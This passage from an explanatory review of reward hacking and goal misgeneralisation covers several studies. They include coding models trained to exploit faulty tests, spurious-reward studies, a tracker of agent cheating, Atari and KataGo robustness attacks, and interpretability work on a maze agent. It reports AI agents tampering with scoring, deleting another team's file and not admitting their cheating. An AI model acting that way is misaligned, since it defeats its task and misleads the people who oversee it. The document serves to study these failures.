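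The wording of the questions also provided hints, since it mentioned a limited evaluator and asked how a wrong program might pass. A high score therefore shows that the model could recognise an exploit when asked, not that it would look for one unprompted. The model disclosed more in its answers to these questions than in its written reasoning.

### Forecasting the hacking

Beigi and colleagues combined the three abilities into one score, the share of fixed hacks on which the model scored at least 4 out of 5 for all three. They took 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began and looked at the hack rate 20 steps later. The table's columns group the checkpoints by their current hack rate.

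| Combined score | Under 5% now | 5–15% now | 15–30% now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

One model with a high score was hardly hacking at first, but it went on to hack more than a model with a low score that was already hacking in 15 to 30 per cent of its submissions. On average, the score passed 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

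This looks useful as a warning, but part of the forecast may simply reflect how far training has progressed. Both the score and the hacking rise during training, so a checkpoint with a high score is usually a later one, closer to the point where hacking increases sharply. The table holds the current hack rate fixed but not the training step. The same doubt applies to the finding that the score explained 77 per cent of the variation in how often checkpoints gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming.

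Across models, the score tracks the hack rate only loosely. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model ended training with a score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8 per cent. An instruction-tuned Llama model had the highest score, 0.82, and hacked 48 per cent of the time, but the main 14-billion-parameter model hacked 65 per cent of the time with a slightly lower score of 0.78. The score seems to be a better measure of what a model can do than of how it will behave.

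Experiments that changed the reward support the same conclusion. At about step 180, when 40 per cent of submissions were hacks, the researchers copied the model and continued training each copy under a different reward, without telling the model. When they closed two of the three weaknesses, hacking shifted to the one still open, which accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of all hacks. When they used the complete tests as the reward, the hack rate fell to 6 per cent within 20 steps and later to 3 per cent, but the combined score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the faulty tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps instead of the original 164, so the correct reward had stopped the behaviour without removing the skill. Only random rewards brought the combined score back to about 0.15, its level in honest models.

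### Removing what the probes found

The researchers also looked for the three abilities in the network's internal activations. They recorded the activations $h$ at the end of each question, before the model began to answer. For each ability, they subtracted the average activation for low-scoring answers from the average for high-scoring ones:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{score} \ge 4} - \bar h_{\text{score} \le 1}.$$

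The component of a new activation along $v$ then predicted how the model's answer would score. Given one answer that scored at least 4 and one that scored lower, the probe ranked them correctly 85 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the ability. With shuffled labels, it did little better than chance. The signals appeared at steps 22, 43 and 96, slightly before the abilities showed up in the answers.

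To test whether the model uses this information, Beigi and colleagues removed the part of the activation that lies along $v$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\frac{v \cdot h}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes everything in that direction and leaves everything orthogonal to it unchanged. Removing the directions for all three abilities lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Accuracy on programming problems without an evaluator hardly changed, from 0.61 to 0.59. Removing a direction associated with successful coding cut this accuracy to 0.44, so the drop in hacking was not just due to general damage.

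This is stronger evidence of a representation than the linear probe of the Pong agents, because removing the information changed the behaviour. But the intervention did not turn hacks into honest solutions. It also reduced the number of programs that passed the faulty tests and some of the complete ones, and it increased ordinary failures. The directions may therefore support a broader skill of writing programs that pass tests, which the model uses for hacking among other things. Beigi and colleagues do not regard the method as a clean remedy.

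### An irrelevant cue and a predicted verdict

The tool-using model showed no sign that it could identify the tag as irrelevant. It might have done so if asked, but Yang's group measured its calls and did not report asking it about the tag. A learned association between the tag and searching is enough to explain everything the model did. The coding model, by contrast, could state both that a program was wrong and that the tests would accept it.

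The two models also had different incentives. The tool-using model got no extra reward for needless searches, and it stopped making them once the reward took its tool calls into account. The coding model got more reward for a successful hack than for an honest failure, so further training on the same tests reinforced the hacking.

These results also bear on whether policies represent reward. Turner argued that a policy can earn reward reliably without representing it, and the tool-using model is compatible with that view. The coding model is closer to Christiano's objection that training favours policies which work out what will be rewarded when the rewarded behaviour often differs from the intended task. The researchers ensured that the two would differ by leaving three weaknesses in the tests. The study shows that training can produce such a policy under those conditions, but not how often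 it does so when designers try to avoid it.

### Better scores from random rewards

A model's score may also rise for reasons unrelated to the information in the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

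The researchers attribute the gain from uninformative rewards to a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math models often write out a solution as program code without running it, and their answers tend to be better when they do. During training with these rewards, the frequency of this habit rose from 65 to over 90 per cent.

A reward that doesn't depend on the answer might strengthen a model's existing habits through GRPO's clipping rule. With a typical setting, the rule removes the incentive to raise a token's probability above 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches this limit at 0.6. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so upward clipping never applies. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but the rule limits increases less for tokens that are already likely.

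Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, propose another explanation, that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark published after the Qwen model, Qwen's rate fell to zero. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance on these, while random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and those gains faded on ten-step problems.

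They also found that some of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from a low starting score. The standard chat format lowered the untrained model's accuracy, and training largely reversed that drop. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list *Spurious Rewards* among papers whose reported scores differ from those in official or standardised evaluations.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both the clipping and the contamination explanations. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2 per cent of tokens, and the model often improved when they switched it off. They also found gains in a Llama model that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, but not in a smaller Qwen model that may also have seen the test. Contamination is therefore not enough to produce the effect. It is less clear whether the effect can occur without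 contamination, because Chen and colleagues report signs of it in both the Llama model's base model and the stronger model it learned from.

Their own explanation is that random rewards do less harm to stronger models. If $n$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct, they calculate the expected loss of encouragement for correct responses as

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}.$$

With 16 responses, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 3 when either four or twelve are. In every case, it equals all the encouragement that accurate rewards would have given, so on average, random rewards do not favour correct responses over wrong ones. The formula helps explain why training fluctuates less for strong models, but it does not explain where an average improvement would come from.

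In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on newly generated problems, which memorised answers cannot explain. They trained two versions of an OLMo 2 model on the same responses with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of general pretraining and the other from shortly afterwards, when the training data had shifted towards selected, task-focused material. When the later version had written the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, and the earlier version gained 2.9. The starting model therefore affects the gain even when the training signal is identical.

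Luck affects the results more than the averages show. When the earlier version had written the responses, the later one rose from 13.5 to 80 per cent in its best run, but the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. Random rewards may move a model in an arbitrary direction that occasionally improves it. This might also explain why Wu and colleagues saw so little improvement on their new problems, since a few runs would usually miss a rare success.

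In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs improved from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23 per cent. The prompt seems to trigger an approach the model already has, which chance updates can then strengthen.

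*Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review, considers the dispute unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It also notes that the original gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition. Whichever explanation is right, a higher score after training does not show that the model learned the rule its reward was meant to teach. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training a comparison model on uninformative rewards to measure how much of a gain depends on the reward.

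### How often current models cheat

Public tests of finished models usually record whether an agent cheated, not which rule led it to cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched a tracker in December 2026 that includes such a test. The test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. For instance, one agent assigned to free space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

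Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The rates for six of them cover almost the whole range from honest behavior to habitual cheating.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
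| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Rates can differ greatly within one company, as they do between Google's two models. This gap makes it unlikely that cheating is an unavoidable result of training capable agents with reinforcement learning. However, the rates depend on the chosen scenarios, and a model with a low rate in these could cheat more often in others.

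The UK government's AI Security Institute found moderate rates of cheating in somewhat older models, which it tested only on cybersecurity tasks. It used a different definition of cheating, which was taking a shortcut that the rules banned or that lay outside the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, each over 475 runs.

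Asking these models about their conduct did not reliably show whether they knew they were cheating. The AI Security Institute reports that they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. When they acknowledged what they had done, they often said it was allowed, and the institute thinks they may sometimes have misunderstood the rules.

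## Testing what a policy relies on by changing the task

An Atari agent can't explain which rule it follows, and a language model's explanation of its own behavior is often wrong. Researchers therefore test what a policy relies on by changing the task. They look for a situation where the candidate rules would lead to different actions, predict what the policy would do under each rule, and compare those predictions with what it actually does.

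Take the mouse that learned to find cheese in one corner of its maze. If it misses the cheese after testers move it, it may be following the corner rule, which leads to the empty corner, or it may have got lost in the altered maze, in which case it could end up anywhere. For an observation $E$, Bayes' rule gives the odds between the corner rule and getting lost:

$$\frac{P(\text{corner} \mid E)}{P(\text{lost} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{corner})}{P(\text{lost})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{corner})}{P(E \mid \text{lost})}.$$

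Suppose a corner-seeking mouse misses the cheese 95 per cent of the time and a lost mouse misses it half the time. If a tester knows only that the mouse missed the cheese, the odds that it is corner-seeking rather than lost rise by a factor of 1.9. The mouse's final position can be much stronger evidence. If a corner-seeking mouse ends up in the corner 90 per cent of the time and a lost mouse 2 per cent, finding the mouse there multiplies the original odds by 45.

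A fall in score is even weaker evidence if the new task is harder, because then even a policy that had learned the intended rule would do worse. Some tests avoid this problem by changing only a cue, as Yang's group did when they gave a model the same mathematics question with and without an irrelevant tag. Few changes to a video game isolate a cue this well, but making the game easier also rules out difficulty as the explanation for a fall.

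### Easier versions of Atari games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse and Blüml, 2025) tested this idea on 17 Atari games. It used HackAtari, a tool that changes a game by overwriting values in its memory while it runs. The standard games have no variants of this kind, so the 2024 paper *HackAtari* introduced an initial set of 50 variations on 16 games. The 2025 study used one to four variations per game, most of them designed to simplify the game or to change something that should not affect a good player, such as colours.

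The researchers tested six deep agents that take the screen as input: DQN, three variants of it (C51, i-DQN and MDQN), PPO, and IMPALA, an actor-critic method designed to train across many machines. The agents had trained only on the original games and could not learn during the test. Each played 30 episodes of every version, but C51 has no results for five of the games.

The study also recruited people online to check that the new versions were easier. Its participant counts are inconsistent, but 160 people completed the study according to the fullest description. Each person was assigned one of 15 games, practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one changed version for 15 minutes. Participants earned a bonus payment for good scores.

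The table gives some of the results, with the score in the original game first and the score in the changed game second.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars stopped | 31 / 8 | 33 / 35 | 18 / 36 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 13,525 / 0 | 6,244 / 0 | 460 / 2,431 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 / 0 | 951 / 0 | 2,626 / 12,192 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 / −1 | 94 / −3 | −3 / −1 |
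| Space Invaders, shields moved | 1,406 / 1,158 | 11,514 / 8,252 | 238 / 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different level | 7,225 / 357 | 3,652 / 631 | 997 / 674 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. To compare changes across games, Delfosse and Blüml subtract the score of random play in each version, because a change can alter how many points are on offer. If $M$ and $R$ are the scores of the agent and of random play in the original game, and $M'$ and $R'$ the scores in the changed one, the relative change is

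$$\frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|}.$$

In Freeway, PPO's score fell from 31 to 7.56 while random play's rose from 0 to 0.53, so PPO's lead over random play shrank by 77 per cent. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents, lost more than half its lead over random play on ten of the 15 games.

Three of the ten games are weaker evidence. In Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist, people also did worse, so the changed versions may not have been easier. In Bowling, IMPALA scored below random play even before the change. In the other seven games, people improved and IMPALA lost most of its lead over random play.

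IMPALA nonetheless stayed above human level on average in the changed games because it remained far ahead in some of them. Human level here means professional testers' scores on the original games. In the changed Space Invaders, for example, IMPALA scored 8,252 points, while a professional scored 1,669 in the original. However, it outscored the study's participants in only five of the changed games, compared with 12 of the 15 originals.

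### What the agents did when the cars stopped

In Freeway, the player walks a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. With the traffic stopped, the player has little to do except keep walking, yet four of the six deep agents made almost no crossings, and PPO made about a quarter of its usual number.

For most of these agents, the lack of moving traffic cannot be the whole explanation for the stalling, and where the cars stood probably mattered too. If the agents had learned to step forward only when a moving car had just gone by, they should also have stalled in a second version of the game, where all the cars stop at the edge. C51, PPO and MDQN instead made 34, 39 and 40 crossings there, more than in ordinary traffic. IMPALA showed the opposite pattern, with 35 crossings in the first version and 11 in the second. Only DQN and i-DQN did badly in both.

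The Kangaroo result fits a specific rule better. Agents that stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys should score almost nothing when there are no enemies to punch. All six agents scored 81 points or fewer without enemies, while people scored five times as much as they had with enemies. But punching brought the most reward in training, so this result exposes a faulty reward and does not show that the agents learned the wrong behaviour from a correct one. The scores also don't show whether the agents stood on the bottom floor punching the air or wandered about, so someone has to watch the games to find out.

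### Unfamiliar or misunderstood

One objection is that an easier game is still unfamiliar to the agent. No agent had seen a road full of parked cars during training, so training did nothing to determine how its network would respond to one. On this view, a drop in performance shows only that training was narrow, which was already known.

The human comparison is meant to address this, since the changed games were also new to people. It establishes that the changes did not make the games harder for a player who understands them. It is less fair as a comparison of how people and networks cope with novelty, because the participants had 15 minutes to learn the new version and the agents could not learn at all. The participants also played the original first, so practice may account for some of their improvement. For seven of the 13 games in which people improved, the confidence intervals for the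 two versions overlap.

Comparing different changes to the same game gives a better answer. In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. PPO scored 391 in the original game and 413 when all the bricks were red, even though this changed a large part of the screen. When the paddle and ball were red instead, it scored 4. Unfamiliarity alone therefore does not explain the collapse, and the agent must depend on how the paddle or the ball looks. It receives the picture in greyscale, so it sees a new colour as a new brightness. The agent may still have learned the right rule for what to do with the ball but be unable to find the ball after the change.

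Testing agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels also helps separate failures of perception from failures of strategy. Delfosse and Blüml tested six such agents. Some receive masks showing where the objects are, and others, such as SCoBots, receive lists of object positions. When the player in Boxing was turned red, all six kept at least 85 per cent of their score. When the enemies were removed from Seaquest, all six scored 0. Giving agents objects thus removed most of their dependence on colour but did not stop them from failing when the game itself changed.

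Agents that received the same kind of input could respond to the same change in opposite ways. When the cars in Freeway stopped moving, the SCoBots improved from 30 crossings to 41, while another agent that received lists of objects dropped from 31 to 0.

The reply therefore answers the objection in part. The study rules out difficulty as the general explanation and shows that most of these policies had not learned a rule as broad as "cross the road" or "climb to the joey". Narrow training and a wrong rule are compatible explanations, because narrow training lets a wrong rule survive. The scores don't show whether an agent competently followed some other rule or just lost its skills. To find out, testers would need to predict the wrong actions as well as the low score, and include a control that looks equally strange but leaves the suspected cue unchanged.

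### Searching for an opponent that wins

Delfosse and Blüml had to think of each change themselves. In adversarial search, a second program looks for situations where a policy fails, as the regret-seeking adversaries did with mazes. The best-known results come from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid and capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

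KataGo is a Go program that plays far above human level. It learned by playing against itself and chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" per move is the usual measure of how much it searches. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker through repeated games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, and in the games it could only place stones or pass.

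Their first attacker beat KataGo without search in 99.9 per cent of games by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and trained another attacker, which found a different strategy. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo form a ring around it, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

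The attacker won 97.3 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits, where KataGo takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

A stronger player would also beat KataGo, so the win rate alone would not reveal a blind spot. But although KataGo beats professionals, the attacker that beats it loses to ordinary club players. Their wins serve the same purpose as the human scores in the Atari study, by showing that the new opponent is not hard to play against. The weakness is also simple enough for a person to exploit. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

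### Attacks on the defended versions

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions in which the attack was under way. The new networks soon became almost immune to the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against the May 2023 version at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended networks, and it began winning again.

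In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. In one, they alternated between training the attacker and training KataGo for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table covers attacks on rings of stones, with each attacker trained against the defence it faced. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

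| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
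| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rates do not fall steadily with each defence, partly because the attackers had different amounts of training. The May 2024 network had trained on positions from the attack that beat its predecessor, but it still lost to a version of that attack that used a larger, more elongated ring.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under that rule and its input marks the moves the rule forbids. The attacker won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

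### A concept with a hole in it

Playing Go well requires judging when a group of stones is in danger. KataGo did this better than any professional in ordinary games, but these attacks showed that it misjudges large rings of stones. Its developer has suggested that the network may assess a group by passing information from stone to stone and adding up the free points next to the group. This gives the right total for a group with ends, but on a large ring the count can go round and include the same points again. A ring with four free points might then count as having twelve after three circuits. Small rings cause no trouble, because they are common and a few layers of the network can cover the whole shape.

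If this is right, KataGo learned a shortcut, and large rings distinguish it from a correct count. Such rings are rare when the program plays itself, so the faulty count did almost no harm in training. The explanation is still a hypothesis. In one version, the fault came from convolutional networks in particular, but the transformer's 78 per cent loss rate is evidence against that. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the more likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself never faces an opponent that aims for rings.

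The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* set out two possibilities early on. KataGo might almost have the right concept, with one or two bugs that further training could remove, or it might have so many small misjudgements that a new attacker could always find another. Later results favour the second possibility. After each defence, new attackers won with rings that differed in size, position or the stones inside them, whereas a person who can handle one such ring can handle the others just as easily. The defended networks seem to have learned the particular shapes they trained on better than the general concept of a ring.

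The defended versions did learn something more general, though. At high search settings, most of them lost less often than the original, and attackers needed more computation for each win. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these programs fail to represent rings at all. Game results can't establish this, since a network might represent that a group is circular without using that information to evaluate danger.

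### What a passed test is worth

A test of this kind can establish that a policy relies on a cue in the situations tried. When PPO's Breakout score drops from 391 to 4 because the paddle and ball are a different colour, no later result can show that the agent was indifferent to their appearance. A passed test supports a much weaker claim. Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials. The largest $p$ that would still produce no failures at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

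$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

For the 50 games that the original attacker failed to win against the May 2023 network, this gives $p = 0.058$. A tester could therefore be fairly confident that this attacker would win fewer than 6 per cent of further games at the same setting. About 300 games without a loss would lower the figure to 1 per cent. Neither figure applies to a different attacker, and the retrained attacker won 47 per cent of its games with KataGo searching more than a hundred times as much.

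Passing a test is more informative when a program has searched hard for failures, but the result still covers only the failures that search could reach. One attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained against the network from their nine rounds won 81 per cent of games when the network used 512 visits, but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. Another attacker won 42 per cent of games against the same network at 65,536 visits, so the first attacker's decline did not show that extra search had nearly removed the weakness.

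## Looking inside a policy for the rule it uses

Behavioural tests cover only the situations that a person thinks of or a search program generates. Evidence from inside the network could help with untested situations, but the evidence that is easiest to produce is also the weakest.

Delfosse and colleagues made importance maps for their Pong agents, which colour the parts of the screen that affect the choice of action. The maps marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays properly. Yet when the agents could not see the opponent, their performance collapsed. Delfosse and Blüml think the agents were using the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height, and they warn that such maps mislead viewers into thinking that an agent attends to everything relevant.

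### Importance maps

One common method blurs a small region $k$ of the screen $x$ and measures how far the network's output moves:

$$S_k = \lVert z(x) - z(x^{(k)}) \rVert.$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the blurred screen and $z$ is the list of the network's scores for the possible actions. Repeating this for every region produces the map. Other methods cover a region in grey, paint over a whole object in the background colour, or calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output.

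The map shows where information enters the calculation but not what the network does with it. Two Pong agents can follow different rules and still have maps that mark the same objects. Suppose one agent keeps level with the ball and looks at the opponent to decide which part of its paddle to hit the ball with. The other keeps level with the opponent and looks at the ball to decide when to start moving. Blurring the ball or either paddle changes the output of both agents, so both maps mark all three objects. The map also doesn't show the direction of the effect. If someone swapped the first agent's outputs for "up" and "down", it would move away from the ball, but its map would stay the same.

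The ball could also have affected the agents' choices, so the Pong maps may have been accurate, but it was a mistake to infer a rule from them.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers often made this inference without checking it. In 11 of the 90 papers they reviewed, they found 46 claims that used importance maps to explain an agent's behaviour. In all 46, researchers interpreted the marked regions as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of what it had learned. Only three came with any further experimental evidence. Some claims could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had seen a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

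Atrey and colleagues then tested a well-known claim about Breakout. A player can knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball through it to hit the top layers. A trained agent's saliency map was bright around such a tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright patch should move with the tunnel. They mirrored the bricks in an editable version of the game, which put the tunnel on the other side. In another test they mirrored the ball and paddle as well. The bright pattern did not carry over in either test, so neither the tunnel nor its position relative to the ball and paddle explained the original map.

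Editing the game has an advantage over blurring the screen because it can produce screens the game could draw itself, such as a mirrored wall that still contains a tunnel, whereas the game never draws a blurred patch.

The test also has limits, because it used one trained agent and checked whether the map moved rather than where the agent sent the ball. An agent that usually dug its tunnel on the same side might have learned to aim only there, so a narrower claim could still be true. Atrey and colleagues recommend using importance maps to suggest hypotheses and testing them by other means.

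### Decoding what the activations carry

A network's activations can provide more specific evidence, because researchers can check whether they carry a particular fact, such as the height of the ball. But in Pong, the ball's height and the opponent's height are hard to tell apart this way, because their correlation was 0.996, which is also what misled the agents. If a network stored only the opponent's height, a probe trained to find the ball's height could still explain about 99 per cent of the variance in the ball's height (0.996 squared is 0.992). To find out which height the network stores, researchers would have to test the probe on screens where the two differ.

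A probe can pass this test even if the network does not use the information. To check whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes, as Beigi and colleagues did with their coding model.

### The cheese inside the maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed work of this kind on a misgeneralizing agent. They studied one of the mouse agents that Langosco, Koch and colleagues had trained. During this agent's training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and its input is a small colour picture of the maze.

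They first studied the mouse's behaviour by letting it run through thousands of mazes with the cheese outside the block. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the route to the cheese split from the route to the corner at some point, which they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of these mazes.

The researchers then tried to predict when it would fail to do so. They used three distances:

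- the straight line from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight line from the decision square to the cheese

A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of such features into a probability, predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent of mazes held out from the fitting. Always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time, so using the three distances removed 38 per cent of the errors. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance grew. The distance from the corner mattered most. Accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent when it was left out, but dropped by less than one percentage point when either of the others was left out.

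The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is a surprising predictor, because only the number of steps would matter to a mouse taking the best route. Mini and colleagues suggest that the sight of nearby cheese attracts the mouse, though they are less sure of this distance as a predictor than of the number of steps. Their caution is justified, because across 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, the regression gave this distance no weight in three and a weight of the opposite sign in another.

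To find where the network represented the cheese's position, the researchers looked at the activations about halfway through it. These 32,768 activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid out like the maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the positive values in channel 55 moved with it. They found 11 such channels by eye.

A mouse that walks past the cheese might have a network that cannot detect cheese outside the training block, and we could not tell from its behaviour alone. The grids make this unlikely, since they marked the cheese in other parts of the maze too.

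### Swapping and editing activations

Mini and colleagues next tested whether the rest of the network uses these channels. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the values of the 11 channels with those from a second maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Otherwise, it should make the mouse act as if the cheese were where it is in the second maze. Over 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11 per cent when they matched.

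The 11 per cent means the channels also carry something other than the cheese's position. A control experiment on 30 mazes supports this. The table gives the average change in the action probabilities over all open squares.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

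Moving the cheese increased the effect of swapping the chosen channels but not the random ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But even with the cheese in the same place, swapping the chosen channels disturbed the policy more than swapping random ones. Mini and colleagues find these results somewhat weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely right. They think the chosen channels may strongly influence the mouse's actions in general.

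In another experiment, the researchers set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position that matched a chosen square, and let the network finish its calculation. The mouse often walked toward that square and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to steer to squares far from the route between the starting corner and the top-right corner, and it sometimes ignored the false cheese just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

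To measure this control, the researchers took the shortest path from the start to the target square and averaged the probabilities of its steps:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}.$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps and $a_i$ is the correct action at step $i$. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures are per step, so they overstate how reliably the edits control a whole path. A mouse that took each correct step with probability 0.647 would follow a ten-step path without deviating only 1.3 per cent of the time, rising to 2.6 per cent at 0.695. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also register the cheese in ways that the researchers had not found.

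They also built a "cheese vector" by recording the activations at the starting square with the cheese present and subtracting the activations without it. When they subtracted this vector as the mouse moved through the maze, it often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. This is guaranteed at the starting square, where the subtraction gives exactly the activations of a maze without cheese, but it mostly held at other squares too. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

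That restriction bears on whether these are representations of a goal, as Mini and colleagues describe them. The vector seems to encode that there is cheese at a certain place, and removing the vector hides the cheese from the mouse rather than making the mouse want it less. Still, the position of the cheese steers the mouse, and arguably that is all a goal is in such a network.

### One wrong goal or several

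Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goal representations are redundant, because several channels encode the cheese's position, and distributed, because these channels are only part of what directs the mouse to the cheese. Repairing a policy by finding its goal and editing it in one place would therefore be hard, even in a small network with a simple task.

The network trained with the cheese in a five-by-five block reached the cheese in most of the mazes where it had to choose, and it used the cheese's position to do so. These results also count against the idea that it learned one wrong goal. That description fits the networks trained with the cheese in the corner square or in a two-by-two block, which did not go after cheese outside the top-right area.

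Mini and colleagues describe the policy as pursuing several goals depending on the context. The single rule "head for the top right, and turn toward the cheese when it is close enough" would fit about as well. This rule would have earned full reward in training, where the cheese was always near the corner but the mouse still had to find its exact position. Under either description, the mouse should miss cheese that is far from the corner.

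The mouse's tendency to go to the top-right corner is less well understood than its tendency to go to the cheese. The researchers made a second vector from two versions of a maze, one of which had an open path reaching further into that corner. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. So they could strengthen the unwanted tendency, but they had not found what normally produces it, and the 11 channels they did find are part of the intended rule of going to the cheese.

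### Policies built from named concepts

Researchers can avoid this kind of search by building the policy from parts that people can read. The SCoBots of Delfosse and colleagues choose an action in separate stages:

$$\text{screen} \to \text{objects} \to \text{relations} \to \text{action}.$$

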